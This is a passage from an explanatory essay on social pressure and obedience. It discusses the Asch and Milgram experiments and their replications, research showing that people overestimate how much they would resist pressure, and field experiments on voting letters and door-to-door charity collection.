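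The effect of paying people for accuracy seems to depend on how hard the task is. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) describes an experiment in which Robert Baron and colleagues offered $20 to the most accurate participants in a test of eyewitness memory. The prize cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was difficult. This would make sense if people conform both to keep up appearances and to find the right answer, since a prize gives them a reason to worry less about appearances when they can see the answer and to rely more on others when they can't. With only 90 participants across four conditions, the result could easily be due to chance.

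Researchers still disagree about which influence was stronger in Asch's experiments. *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* argues that it was mainly information, since a unanimous group is normally a very reliable source. The premise is true, but the argument has trouble explaining the effect of the ally who was even more wrong than the majority. He gave participants no reason to think that the correct line was correct, though he did remind them that people in the room could make mistakes. This and the results from private answers make it likely that most participants who gave in at least suspected that the group was wrong.

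### From lines to politics

Later studies have replicated Asch's result, though his figure seems somewhat high. Franzen and Mader report that Rod Bond and Peter Smith, in a 1996 meta-analysis, found an average error rate of 25 per cent across 44 close replications, most of which used male students in the United States. Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions* adds that conformity has declined somewhat in North America since the 1950s and varies between cultures, but that researchers have found a good deal of it wherever they have looked.

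Franzen and Mader ran their own version of Asch's experiment in 2021 with 210 people at the University of Bern, each in a room with five of the researchers' helpers. Participants who were offered no reward followed the group's mistakes 33 per cent of the time. A randomly chosen half could earn one Swiss franc for each correct answer, which reduced the figure to 25 per cent. A larger reward might well have reduced it further. The researchers also measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness to new experiences was clearly connected with giving in, so the consistent differences that Asch noticed between people remain mostly unexplained.

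The same participants then answered yes or no to five political questions after hearing the group's answers. The experimenters randomly assigned the group to favour or oppose each proposal.

| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Said yes when the group said yes | Said yes when the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |
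| The employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| The federal government | 27% | 3% |

The average gap was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader note is close to the 33 per cent for lines. The two numbers are comparable if a fixed share of people repeat whatever the group says and everyone else says what they think. The honest answers then add equally to both columns, so the gap between the columns is the share of followers. For trade unions, 43 per cent would be followers. The other 57 per cent would include the 29 per cent who said yes when the group said no, so about half of those speaking for themselves would have supported the unions. Real behaviour is certainly less tidy, and people might resist the group more on one side of a question than on the other.

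Support for the proposals falls in the same order in both columns. The group could make a proposal far more or less popular, but it didn't make the government more popular than the unions. These figures are for the participants as a whole, so individual rankings may have changed. Still, the figures would be very surprising if the participants' political views had played only a small part in their answers. The questions were fairly bland, and Franzen and Mader warn that many students may hardly have thought about them before. The group might have influenced people with firm opinions much less.

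### The shock machine

Milgram wanted to know how far people would go when their actions, unlike a wrong answer about a line, seemed to hurt someone else. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men from in and around New Haven, including postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers, for what he described as a study of memory at Yale University. He paid each man $4.50 and told him that the money was for turning up and was his to keep whatever happened next.

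Each participant met another apparent volunteer, a mild-mannered accountant who was working for Milgram. They drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but "Teacher" was written on both slips. The participant watched staff strap the learner into a chair in the next room and attach an electrode to his wrist. Staff then gave the participant a real 45-volt shock to convince him that the machine worked.

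The machine had 30 switches, from 15 volts to 450, labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The participant read out pairs of words and tested the learner on them. After each mistake, the participant had to press the next higher switch. The learner received no shocks and answered from a script, with about three wrong answers for every right one. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter, a stern man in a grey coat, told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded once more after 315 volts and then made no further sound.

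If a participant hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four replies in a fixed order. He first said "Please continue", then that the experiment required the participant to continue, then that continuing was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the participant still refused, the session ended.

All 40 men went as far as 300 volts. Five stopped there and nine more stopped by 375, while the other 26 continued to 450. Far more men reached the人 end than anyone Milgram asked had expected. Many were clearly miserable. They sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 had bouts of nervous laughter. One observer saw a confident businessman reduced within 20 minutes to muttering "Oh God, let's stop it" while he continued to obey every instruction.

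Milgram concluded that the men were "often acting against their own values", because many of them condemned the shocks while giving them. He hadn't asked about their values beforehand. But a man who says he wants to stop and then presses the next switch is a better example of Turchin's claim than anything recorded at Stanford, because his stated preference and his action conflict within the same minute. The experimenter also had no way to punish him for leaving.

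### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment between August 1961 and May 1962. *Meta-Milgram* (Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collected the results. (Alexander Haslam, of the BBC prison study, is a different researcher.) The standard version in the table differs slightly from the one above, because the participant can hear the learner cry out through the wall. The other rows show what happened when Milgram changed one feature of the situation.

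| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: learner in another room, cries out | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner only pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Experimenter leaves and gives a phone number | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
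| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Participant chooses the level, with no orders | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Milgram's version with two experimenters who disagree had two parts, so its obedience rate depends on how one counts. Haslam and colleagues used the second part because the first ended at 150 volts. According to an article in Scientific American, nobody went to 450 volts when two authorities argued.

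Small differences in the table probably mean little. Milgram ran one version twice with different actors, and 26 of 40 participants obeyed the first pair but 20 of 40 obeyed the second. Groups of 40 can easily differ by that much through chance. Haslam and colleagues analysed 740 participants together and found eight features that reliably affected obedience, including peers who refused, an absent experimenter and a learner close at hand. Location wasn't among the eight, although textbooks often cite Yale's prestige to explain why obedience fell to 47.5 per cent when Milgram moved from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport.

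Some of these features weaken the pressure to continue, as when fellow teachers refuse or the experimenter leaves the room. When the learner moves into the same room, the experimenter's orders stay the same and only the victim is closer. Obedience still fell from 62.5 to 40 per cent, then to 30 per cent when the participant had to hold the learner's hand down, and it was lower still when the learner was a friend or relative. The most likely explanation is that participants cared about not hurting the learner, and that this concern mattered more when the harm was harder to ignore. If it had played only a small role, moving the learner closer should have made little difference.

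In the version without orders, which comes closest to showing what people would choose if left alone, only one person in 40 went to 450 volts. The comparison with the standard version isn't perfect, because Milgram removed both the rule about raising the voltage and the experimenter's insistence on it. But the difference is about 60 percentage points, so there is little doubt that most of the men who went to 450 volts in the standard version did so because the experimenter told them to.

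In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, Haslam and Reicher (2012) argue that such varied results can't show blind obedience, and note that across all the versions most people refused to go to the end, with only 43.6 per cent doing so. That overall rate is not very informative, because it depends on which versions Milgram decided to run. It would have been lower with more refusing peers, and higher with more participants who left the switch to someone else. The variation in the table is much better evidence for their argument, since people who obeyed blindly would have ignored the learner's distance and the two experimenters arguing. It refutes the idea that people do whatever an authority tells them, but it doesn't weaken the claim that social pressure influences behaviour, because it is also the best evidence for that claim.

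### Stopping at 150 volts

No ethics committee would now approve Milgram's full procedure. In a partial replication published in 2009, Jerry Burger screened out vulnerable volunteers and stopped everyone at 150 volts. In the version he copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants (82.5 per cent) had continued past that point, and 26 of those 33 had gone on to 450 volts. Among Burger's participants, 70 per cent were ready to continue past 150 volts. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* describes his rates as "only slightly lower" than Milgram's.

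According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, participants in Burger's experiment who saw another person refuse obeyed as often as those who didn't. This doesn't fit with the earlier experiments, in which one ally was enough to stop most of Asch's participants from conforming, and two refusing teachers cut obedience to 10 per cent in Milgram's laboratory. Perhaps one refusal isn't enough to counter an experimenter who keeps insisting, or perhaps it came too early to matter, before the learner had complained much.

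Dariusz Doliński and colleagues used a similar procedure in Poland and found even higher obedience. In their study, published in 2017, 90 per cent of the 80 participants pressed all ten switches. Neither study can show how many people would have gone to 450 volts, but together they make it unlikely that Milgram's results were limited to American men in the early 1960s.

*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), which reports a Polish experiment, points out that Milgram's "teachers" only checked answers and never taught. Participants who have to teach the learner may obey less. This fits the pattern in Milgram's table, where people were less willing to hurt someone they had more to do with.

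### Did they believe in the shocks?

If participants knew the learner was safe, they could press every switch without acting against any value. Milgram thought almost all of them believed the shocks were real. When he asked them how painful the last few shocks had been, their average answer was 13.42 on a 14-point scale.

Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata looked in more detail at whether participants believed the shocks were real, but didn't publish the results. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues later analysed them in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020). In 18 of 23 versions, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. If belief made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts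 doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an analysis of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions. Most of the obedient participants justified themselves by saying they hadn't thought the learner was really being harmed.

Participants who had just pressed a switch marked "Danger" had an obvious reason to say they doubted that the learner was being hurt. Murata spoke to them after the shocks and could hardly have asked about the learner's pain any earlier, so some of the doubt may be an excuse they found later. Their distress also needs an explanation. Participants who were certain that nobody was being hurt would have had little reason to tremble, though those who were only fairly sure might have had plenty.

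Researchers can use real shocks to make sure participants believe they are causing pain. For *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar tested 70 volunteers in Belgium, who took turns giving each other mildly painful shocks. Each volunteer heard 64 orders to give a shock and 32 orders not to, and could see the other person's hand twitch on a screen. Twenty of the 70 refused no more than five times. The victims had agreed to the shocks and could stop the experiment, so we can't conclude much about obedience at 450 volts. But some people clearly will hurt a stranger repeatedly on instruction, even when they know the pain is real.

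Participants' doubts about whether the shocks were real are a bigger problem for Milgram's conclusions than for the ordinary view that people act on their preferences. If Perry and colleagues are right, participants who believed they were hurting the learner tended to obey less. That would mean their wish not to hurt him affected their behaviour, even if it often wasn't enough to make them stop.

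### Did they believe in the science?

Haslam and Reicher accept that many participants thought the shocks were real, but argue that people obeyed because they identified with the experimenter and believed his research was worthwhile. Psychologists call this explanation **engaged followership**. Haslam and Reicher favour a similar explanation for the guards at Stanford. If it is correct, obedient participants were putting one value, the progress of science, ahead of another, rather than abandoning their values under pressure.

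In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants tended to continue when the experimenter said that the experiment required it, but they typically refused when he told them that they had no other choice. This is evidence against the view that people simply follow orders, because the reply that sounded most like an order worked worst. But the experimenter used that reply only after the others had failed, so the men who heard it had already resisted three times and might have refused whatever he said next.

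David Kaposi, a psychologist who has studied the recordings of Milgram's obedience experiments, offers a simpler explanation in *‘Please continue’*. He argues that the experimenter's politeness kept participants in the experiment, and that they quit as soon as they thought he was being rude.

Haslam and Reicher also found that obedience was higher in the versions of Milgram's experiment where participants were likely to identify more with the experimenter than with the learner. Nobody had measured identification in Milgram's participants, though. The ratings came from social psychologists and students who read about the versions decades later and judged how a participant would probably have felt. The psychologists, at least, may well have known which versions had produced the most obedience.

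Le and Caspar measured identification directly, by asking participants questions such as whether they felt strong ties with the experimenter. Those who identified with her more were no less likely to disobey. With only 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but Le and Caspar list several other experiments with real shocks that also failed to find a reliable link. These results count against the theory but don't refute it, because an experimenter who orders mild shocks between consenting volunteers may not inspire the same loyalty as one who seems to be leading important research at Yale.

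Newer evidence from the original tapes raises a different difficulty, because even the obedient participants often broke the experiment's rules. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recorded sessions to see whether participants had carried out the memory test properly. For each shock, the participant was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. No obedient participant did this every time. Many read the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it. On average, obedient participants broke the rules in 48.4 per cent of these sequences, compared with 30.6 per cent for those who eventually quit, counting only the period before they refused.

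Participants who were willing to hurt a man for a memory experiment might be expected to run the memory test carefully. The obedient participants made more mistakes on average than those who quit, but this comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the difference may be partly due to how long they stayed. Everyone made fewer mistakes early on, when the learner was fairly quiet, and those who quit missed some of the most distressing parts. Stress could also make a sincere believer in science careless, and, as Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge, nobody can tell from the tapes what participants were thinking.

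The strongest support for engaged followership may be what some participants wrote afterwards. One said he was happy to have been "of service" and that Milgram should continue his experiments as long as good could come of them. But Milgram had by then praised participants for contributing to science, so they may have adopted this reason later. Other participants gave many different reasons, and Le and Caspar cite a detailed analysis of the interviews which concluded that identification with the experimenter was too simple an explanation. Some men probably thought the research justified the shocks, while others doubted that anyone was in pain or couldn't bring themselves to walk out on a polite stranger. Milgram didn't ask them before the session how much any of these things mattered to them, so we can't tell how many of the 26 who went to 450 volts were acting against their own values.

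## How well do people foresee what they will do under pressure?

Milgram asked several groups to predict what his participants would do. He gave 14 final-year Yale psychology students a detailed description of the experiment and told them to imagine 100 Americans of various ages and occupations taking part. Milgram reports that the students expected an average of 1.2 of the 100 to continue to 450 volts, and the most pessimistic student expected three. In the actual experiment, 26 of the 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

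In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram recalls that psychiatrists, college students, middle-class adults and academics in the behavioural sciences made similar predictions about his obedience experiment. The psychiatrists expected most participants to stop by 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. They thought 4 per cent would reach 300 volts and about one in a thousand would give the highest shock.

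A written description may leave out too much for people to predict the result, as Milgram thought possible. But observers who watched sessions through a one-way mirror often couldn't believe what they saw, and even people who knew the experiment well kept underestimating obedience. When Milgram let participants choose the voltage themselves, one in 40 gave the strongest shock, which is close to the students' prediction of 1.2 per cent. The students seem to have had a good idea of how many people would do this if left alone, but to have expected the experimenter's orders to change almost nothing.

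These forecasts were about strangers, and people who misjudge strangers might still predict their own behaviour accurately. Several later researchers tested this by asking one group of people what they would do in a situation and putting a similar group in it.

### Forecasts and behaviour

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 young women to imagine an interview for a research assistant job. In the scenario, a 32-year-old male interviewer asks whether they have a boyfriend, whether people find them desirable, and whether they think it is important for women to wear bras to work. The instructions were to write how they would react, not how they should. Sixty-eight per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 16 per cent said they would walk out.

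The researchers then advertised such a job and interviewed 50 women who applied. A randomly chosen half heard the same three questions, mixed with 13 ordinary ones. The other half heard questions that were about as surprising but not harassing, such as whether people found them morbid. All 25 women in the harassing interviews answered every question. None walked out, told the interviewer off or reported him. Thirty-six per cent politely asked him why he wanted to know, but most of them waited until the end, when he invited questions.

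A sample of 25 can't show that no woman would refuse. If 12 per cent of women would refuse, a sample this small would still contain no refusals about one time in 25. But even 12 per cent is far below the 68 per cent predicted. The bigger weakness is that the researchers didn't randomly assign women to imagine the interview or attend it. The applicants were a little older, and because they had answered an advertisement for work, they presumably cared more about the job than the women who only imagined the interview.

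Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns avoided this problem in two experiments published in 2019. They were interested in police searches because American police can search people who consent, and judges then have to estimate how free a reasonable person would have felt to refuse. In the first experiment, 203 students came to a university laboratory and were randomly assigned either to receive a request or only to read about it. The experimenter asked those who received it to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room "to check for some things". The readers sat in the same laboratory and imagined the same experimenter asking them. About 28 per cent of the readers said they would comply, but 100 of the 103 students who received the request did so. Bohns later recalled that two weeks passed before anyone refused.

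Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, made the request more intrusive by asking to read the search history on participants' phones. While 27 per cent predicted that they would agree, 92 per cent agreed. The researchers found a similar gap when they asked to search people's bags and when they tested a more representative sample.

In these experiments people gave up only their own privacy. In an Amsterdam experiment published in 2012, Philip Zimbardo, Piero Bocchiaro and Paul Van Lange tested whether people would put their friends at risk. A stern experimenter asked each of 149 students to name some fellow students. He then described an earlier sensory deprivation study in which all six participants had panicked and he had ignored two who asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat it in Amsterdam, and told each student to write an enthusiastic message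 persuading the friends they had named to take part. The message had to include words such as "superb" and leave out the harmful effects. Students could refuse, and could also report the study by putting a form in a box for the university's research committee.

About 77 per cent of participants wrote the message and did not report the study, 14 per cent refused, and 9 per cent reported the study. Most of those who reported the study had also written the message, so 83 per cent wrote it in all. Of 138 other students at the same university who read a description of the experiment, 4 per cent said they would obey and 65 per cent said they would report the study.

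In 2009, Kerry Kawakami and three colleagues published an experiment on how people react to racism. According to Subrahmanyan in the Yale Daily News, they divided 120 volunteers, none of them Black, into three groups. One group sat in a room with two actors, one Black and one white, who posed as participants. The Black actor left, supposedly to fetch his phone, and in the main versions of the experiment the white actor then made a racist remark about him. The volunteers later chose one of the two men as a partner. The other groups read about the incident or watched it on video, and predicted whom they would choose.

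Yale Alumni Magazine reports that 75 per cent of the readers and 83 per cent of the viewers expected to choose the Black man. But according to York University, where Kawakami taught, 63 per cent of the people who saw the incident live chose the white man. The magazine gives this figure as 71 per cent and the number of participants as 196. The accounts differ in detail, but the gap between prediction and behaviour is large in both.

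| Study | Behaviour | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram | Continue to 450 volts | 1.2% (about others) | 65% |
| Woodzicka and LaFrance | Refuse to answer a harassing question | 68% | 0% |
| Kawakami's 2009 experiment | Choose the man who made a racist remark | 17–25% | 63% |
| Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange | Obey the request to mislead friends | 4% | 77% |
| Sommers and Bohns, 2019 | Hand over an unlocked phone | 28% | 97% |
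| Sommers and Bohns, 2024 | Let a stranger read their search history | 27% | 92% |

In every case, people expected more resistance than they or others went on to show. In a smaller experiment by Jennifer Randall Crosby and Johannes Wilson, half of the respondents predicted that they would confront someone who made a homophobic insult, but none of the people who heard one did.

### Why the forecasts go wrong

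People may underrate how unpleasant it is to refuse. In Woodzicka and LaFrance's research, 27 per cent of the women who imagined the interview expected to feel angry and only 2 per cent expected to feel afraid. Of the women who went through it, 16 per cent reported anger and 40 per cent reported at least some fear. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the applicants rated a list of moods, while the other women seem to have described their feelings in their own words. Applicants who reported more fear were less likely to challenge the interviewer (a correlation of -0.40), while anger had no clear link to whether they did. Fear was higher among these applicants than among the women who were asked the odd but harmless questions, so ordinary interview nerves can't fully explain it.

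Leaf Van Boven and colleagues found more direct evidence by changing how forecasters felt. They asked students whether they would dance on stage, and students who answered well in advance were more likely to say they would than to do it on the day. Students who had just watched a frightening film predicted more accurately, presumably because people who are already anxious can more easily imagine being anxious. A film that made students angry also improved their predictions, so perhaps any strong unpleasant feeling helps.

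In Kawakami's experiment, the people who saw the incident reported little distress, so they seem to have cared less than the forecasters expected to. Underestimated fear doesn't explain their choice of partner because, as National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism* points out, the researchers never asked anyone to confront the man who had made the remark. Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019), in *Confronting intergroup bias*, reviewed research on racism and sexism and also found that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them. Together with the interview study, this suggests that people overestimate how indignant they will be and underestimate how uneasy they will be. Either mistake would lead them to predict more resistance than they will show.

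Another explanation is that people imagine the event without how quickly it happens or the presence of others. Someone reading about a request can take their time, with nobody waiting for an answer. In the first phone experiment, 56 of the 103 students who faced the request handed over their phones without hesitating, and only two voiced any unease or objection. Participants in the later experiments also reported acting more mindlessly than forecasters had expected. The applicants who asked about the harassing questions only at the end of the interview may have needed time to work out a polite way to object.

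But lack of time can't be the main cause in Amsterdam. The experimenter left each student alone for three minutes before the task and seven minutes during it, and most still wrote the message. Being alone should also have made it easier to disobey, although the students knew he was coming back.

Forecasters might also have had a different idea of what would happen to someone who refused. In Sommers and Bohns's second phone experiment, however, people who read about the request and people who received it gave similar answers when asked whether they could have refused and still been paid. Sommers and Bohns also told half of the participants that they had the right to refuse without losing any money. Among those who then faced the request, 83 per cent complied, compared with 90 per cent of those who weren't told this. With about 50 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be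 due to chance. Forecasters who read the statement predicted more compliance than those who didn't (30 per cent compared with 12), perhaps because the reassurance made the request sound less sinister.

A less charitable explanation, though probably only a partial one, is that people describe the person they wish to be, because nobody likes to tell a researcher that they would help to mislead their friends. If that were the whole explanation, forecasts should improve when people have a reason to be accurate and nothing to boast about. In the 2024 research, the gap remained even when Sommers and Bohns paid for accuracy. In 2019, they had also asked 99 people online to predict how other people had behaved. Over six months in 2006, Los Angeles police had asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and the participants could earn a dollar by guessing, to within three, how many had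 agreed. Their average guess was 65 per cent, but according to the police figures, all but three drivers had agreed.

The police may have failed to record some refusals, but they would have had to miss thousands for the average guess to be right. Some people probably flatter themselves when they predict their own behaviour, but that wouldn't explain a wrong guess about drivers in Los Angeles. They also seem to underestimate how readily people in general comply.

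### Forecasts about other people

People typically believe they are more generous and selfless than their peers. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) points out that this belief could come from thinking too well of oneself or too badly of everyone else. Researchers can find out which by asking people to predict both their own behaviour and their peers', then comparing the predictions with what people do. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes the results of several such comparisons.

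| Behaviour | Self-forecast | Forecast about others | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Help pick up spilled puzzle pieces when alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Help pick them up in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

People were too optimistic about both themselves and others, but much more so about themselves. Their forecasts about others were nearly right for the game and the election.

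The puzzle experiment is an especially good test of whether people foresee social pressure, because the researchers collected forecasts for two situations that differed only in who else was there. When a research assistant spilled the pieces, the presence of others made students 27 percentage points less likely to help, partly because each could see the others doing nothing. Students predicted the effect on other people quite accurately, at 22 points, but expected hardly any effect on themselves.

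Students in the group helped 67 points less often than the self-forecasts implied, but students who were alone also fell short, by 40 points. Only the remaining 27 points came from failing to foresee the effect of the group. In the harassment study and the first phone experiment, people made forecasts only for the situation with pressure, so some of the large gaps in those studies may also come from people's general optimism about themselves.

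Dunning calls the underlying mistake **misguided exceptionalism**. People understand that circumstances constrain others, but they think their own conduct comes from their intentions and character. He gives an example unrelated to moral courage, in which researchers offered people a service that would monitor their spending and send them tips on saving. People thought the service would barely change their own chances of keeping to a budget but would raise other people's by 17 percentage points. It actually raised people's chances by about 11 points.

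If Dunning is right, most people already know enough to forecast their own behaviour, and their forecasts would be more accurate if they asked what others would do in their place. Erna, for instance, might predict that she would take the last apple while correctly predicting that most other guests would leave it. She could improve her self-forecast by assuming that she is like them.

People sometimes predict their own behaviour accurately. At a summer school on Mallorca, children predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later the researchers asked them to give some away. British children gave far fewer than they had predicted, but Spanish children gave, on average, as many as they had predicted. Both groups predicted their peers' generosity accurately. Dunning attributes the difference between the groups to the greater emphasis on personal independence in British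 children's upbringing. However, sweets at a summer school are a narrow basis for comparing cultures.

Misguided exceptionalism explains much less of the error when someone in authority makes the request. Of the students in Amsterdam who made forecasts, 4 per cent said they would obey, and they thought 19 per cent of average students would. In fact, 77 per cent obeyed. Of the 73-point error in the self-forecasts, 15 points came from thinking themselves better than their fellow students and 58 from misjudging students in general. Milgram's forecasters and the people who guessed about the Los Angeles drivers were also badly wrong about others. In the first phone experiment, people even thought a reasonable person would be less likely to hand over the phone than they themselves would be, although some may have taken "reasonable" to mean "sensible".

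Familiarity may explain the difference. Most students have seen people walk past a charity stall or leave someone else to clear up a mess, but few have watched a stranger decide whether to hand over a phone. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since the students who expected hostile guards in Zimbardo's prison had presumably never worked in one. They may have relied on films and news reports instead. People seem to understand some situations well and others hardly at all, so Dunning's advice to ask what others would do should work best for ordinary situations.

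### How many people were wrong?

One group of students predicted their response to the phone request and another group received it, but the results still limit how many could have misjudged themselves. About 28 per cent of the first group said they would comply, and 97 per cent of the second group did. If the first group would have behaved like the second, at least 69 per cent of them wrongly predicted that they would refuse. On the same assumption, the share who were wrong in either direction could be at most about 75 per cent, because hardly anybody refused.

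The limits are much wider when behaviour is more mixed. In the cooperation game, 84 per cent of people said they would cooperate and 61 per cent did. The share who predicted their own choice wrongly could be as low as 23 per cent, if everyone who cooperated had said they would, or as high as 55 per cent, if everyone who said they would betray their partner cooperated instead.

One of the voting studies that Dunning describes followed the same people from forecast to behaviour. Overall, they overestimated how likely they were to vote, but their forecasts still helped to separate voters from non-voters, with a correlation of 0.51 between forecast and behaviour. Other students, who were strangers to them, made forecasts from only five facts about each person's view of the election. Those forecasts had a correlation of 0.48, so people's knowledge of themselves gave them very little advantage.

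A wrong forecast also doesn't show that someone acted against their values. The women who imagined the interview had no job at stake, whereas refusing to answer might well have ended the real applicants' chances. An applicant who disliked the questions but wanted the job may have acted on her strongest preference at that moment. The forecasters would then have misjudged which of their preferences would be strongest in the interview. Similarly, a student might care about privacy but care even more about not making a fuss in front of a polite experimenter.

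The Amsterdam experiment is harder to explain in this way, because obeying meant misleading friends about a frightening study. Some students who refused said that taking part would have gone against their principles, while some who obeyed said only that the experimenter had asked them to. Many of the 65 per cent who said they would report the study probably thought reporting it was right, and that belief is closer to a declared value than to a prediction. But the researchers didn't separately ask the forecasters how important protecting their friends was to them, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from weak values and how much from strong values that people didn't act on under pressure.

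Selective publication could exaggerate these gaps too. This is less of a concern for the phone and bag searches, because Sommers and Bohns registered their plans before collecting data in all five experiments and found a gap each time. Registration makes it harder to adjust an analysis until something striking appears, but it doesn't make the situations typical. To learn how often people misjudge themselves, researchers would need to draw situations at random from ordinary life, including the many routine ones in which most people probably know what they will do.

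## How does everyday social pressure change what people do and say?

Political scientists and economists have used election reminders and charity collectors to run experiments on people in their own homes, most of whom didn't know they were taking part. These situations are much closer to ordinary life than Milgram's shock experiments, and the pressure is milder. It often pushes people towards things they say they value, such as voting or giving to charity.

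### A letter before the election

Many citizens regard voting as a duty, and surveys regularly find that more people claim to have voted than did. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, tested whether more people would vote if others might find out that they hadn't. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, they randomly assigned 180,002 households to receive one of four letters or no letter.

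Every letter urged people to do their civic duty and vote, and the first said little else. The second added that researchers would check public records to see whether they voted, but would keep the result private. The third listed which members of the household had voted in two elections in 2004 and promised an updated chart after the primary. The fourth also listed the neighbours' voting records, so recipients could expect their neighbours to see theirs.

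| Letter | Turnout | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | – |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| Researchers will check | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| Household's own record | 34.5% | 4.8 |
| Household's and neighbours' records | 37.8% | 8.1 |

About 20,000 households received each letter, so chance can't explain the pattern. Each letter cost 30 cents, and the fourth produced one extra vote for every $1.93 spent, compared with roughly $20 for a typical door-to-door campaign. For people who believed in voting but usually didn't vote, the pressure brought behaviour closer to a declared value.

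Most recipients still did what they would have done anyway. If the fourth letter discouraged nobody from voting, then out of every 100 people who received it, about 30 would have voted without it, 8 voted because of it, and 62 did not vote even though their neighbours might find out. Some of the 62 presumably never read it. Both candidates for governor were unopposed in their primaries, so the effect might be different in an election that people cared more about.

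Gerber and colleagues describe the decision to vote with a simple model. A person votes if

*pB* + *β*₁*D* + *απ* + *β*₃*πD* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *B* is how much the person prefers one candidate to the other, and *C* is the time and effort voting takes. *D* is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and *π* is the person's estimate of the chance that others will learn whether they voted. The constants *β*₁ and *α* set how much duty and this exposure count. Since *p* is tiny, the first term hardly matters, and the decision depends mainly on duty, exposure, and the time and effort involved.

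The constant *β*₃ is positive if exposure strengthens the sense of duty and negative if exposure weakens it. It could easily be negative, because people sometimes react against heavy-handed demands. In one earlier experiment, telling people not to litter made them litter more. Gerber and colleagues used past voting as a rough measure of duty and found that the letters raised the underlying inclination to vote by about the same amount in frequent and occasional voters. This suggests that *β*₃ is close to zero, so that pressure adds to existing motives without replacing them. However, past voting is an imperfect guide to how strongly someone feels the duty, since a regular voter may have been voting all along because a spouse was watching.

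Many people who received the fourth letter rang the number printed on it and demanded to be taken off the mailing list. J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises randomised trials, reports that the effect faded over time, though a historic presidential contest may have overshadowed it.

### A knock at the door

Someone who gives money to a door-to-door collector may want to help the charity, or may just find it hard to say no. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, separated these motives by warning people that a collector was coming. People who enjoy giving would be expected to try to be home, and those who give only because they can't face refusing would be expected to try to be out.

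Between April and October 2008, collectors approached 7,668 households in towns around Chicago to ask for donations to either a well-regarded local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity that few residents knew. Some households found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. Others found a flyer with a box they could tick if they didn't want to be disturbed. The rest had no warning.

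Without a warning, 41 per cent of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this to about 37 per cent, and the flyer with the box to about 32 per cent. The plain flyer did not change how many people gave, perhaps because it helped willing donors to be in as well as reluctant ones to be out. The flyer with the box reduced the share of households giving to the hospital from about 7 per cent to 5, and to the other charity from about 5 per cent to 3.

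Almost all the lost donations were of $10 or less, an amount people might give to end an awkward conversation. Only one household gave by post or online, although both options were open to people who wanted to help but disliked talking to collectors. Larger donations rose slightly, whereas they would probably have fallen if the flyer had made the charities look less respectable.

DellaVigna and colleagues also estimated how much it costs people, in dollars, to refuse in person. To measure how readily people change their plans for money, they asked another 11,900 households to complete a five- or ten-minute survey for $0, $5 or $10, and announced some of these visits with flyers too. The response to the payments showed how much money it takes to bring more people to the door. From this, they calculated how large a cost would keep as many people away as the charity flyers did.

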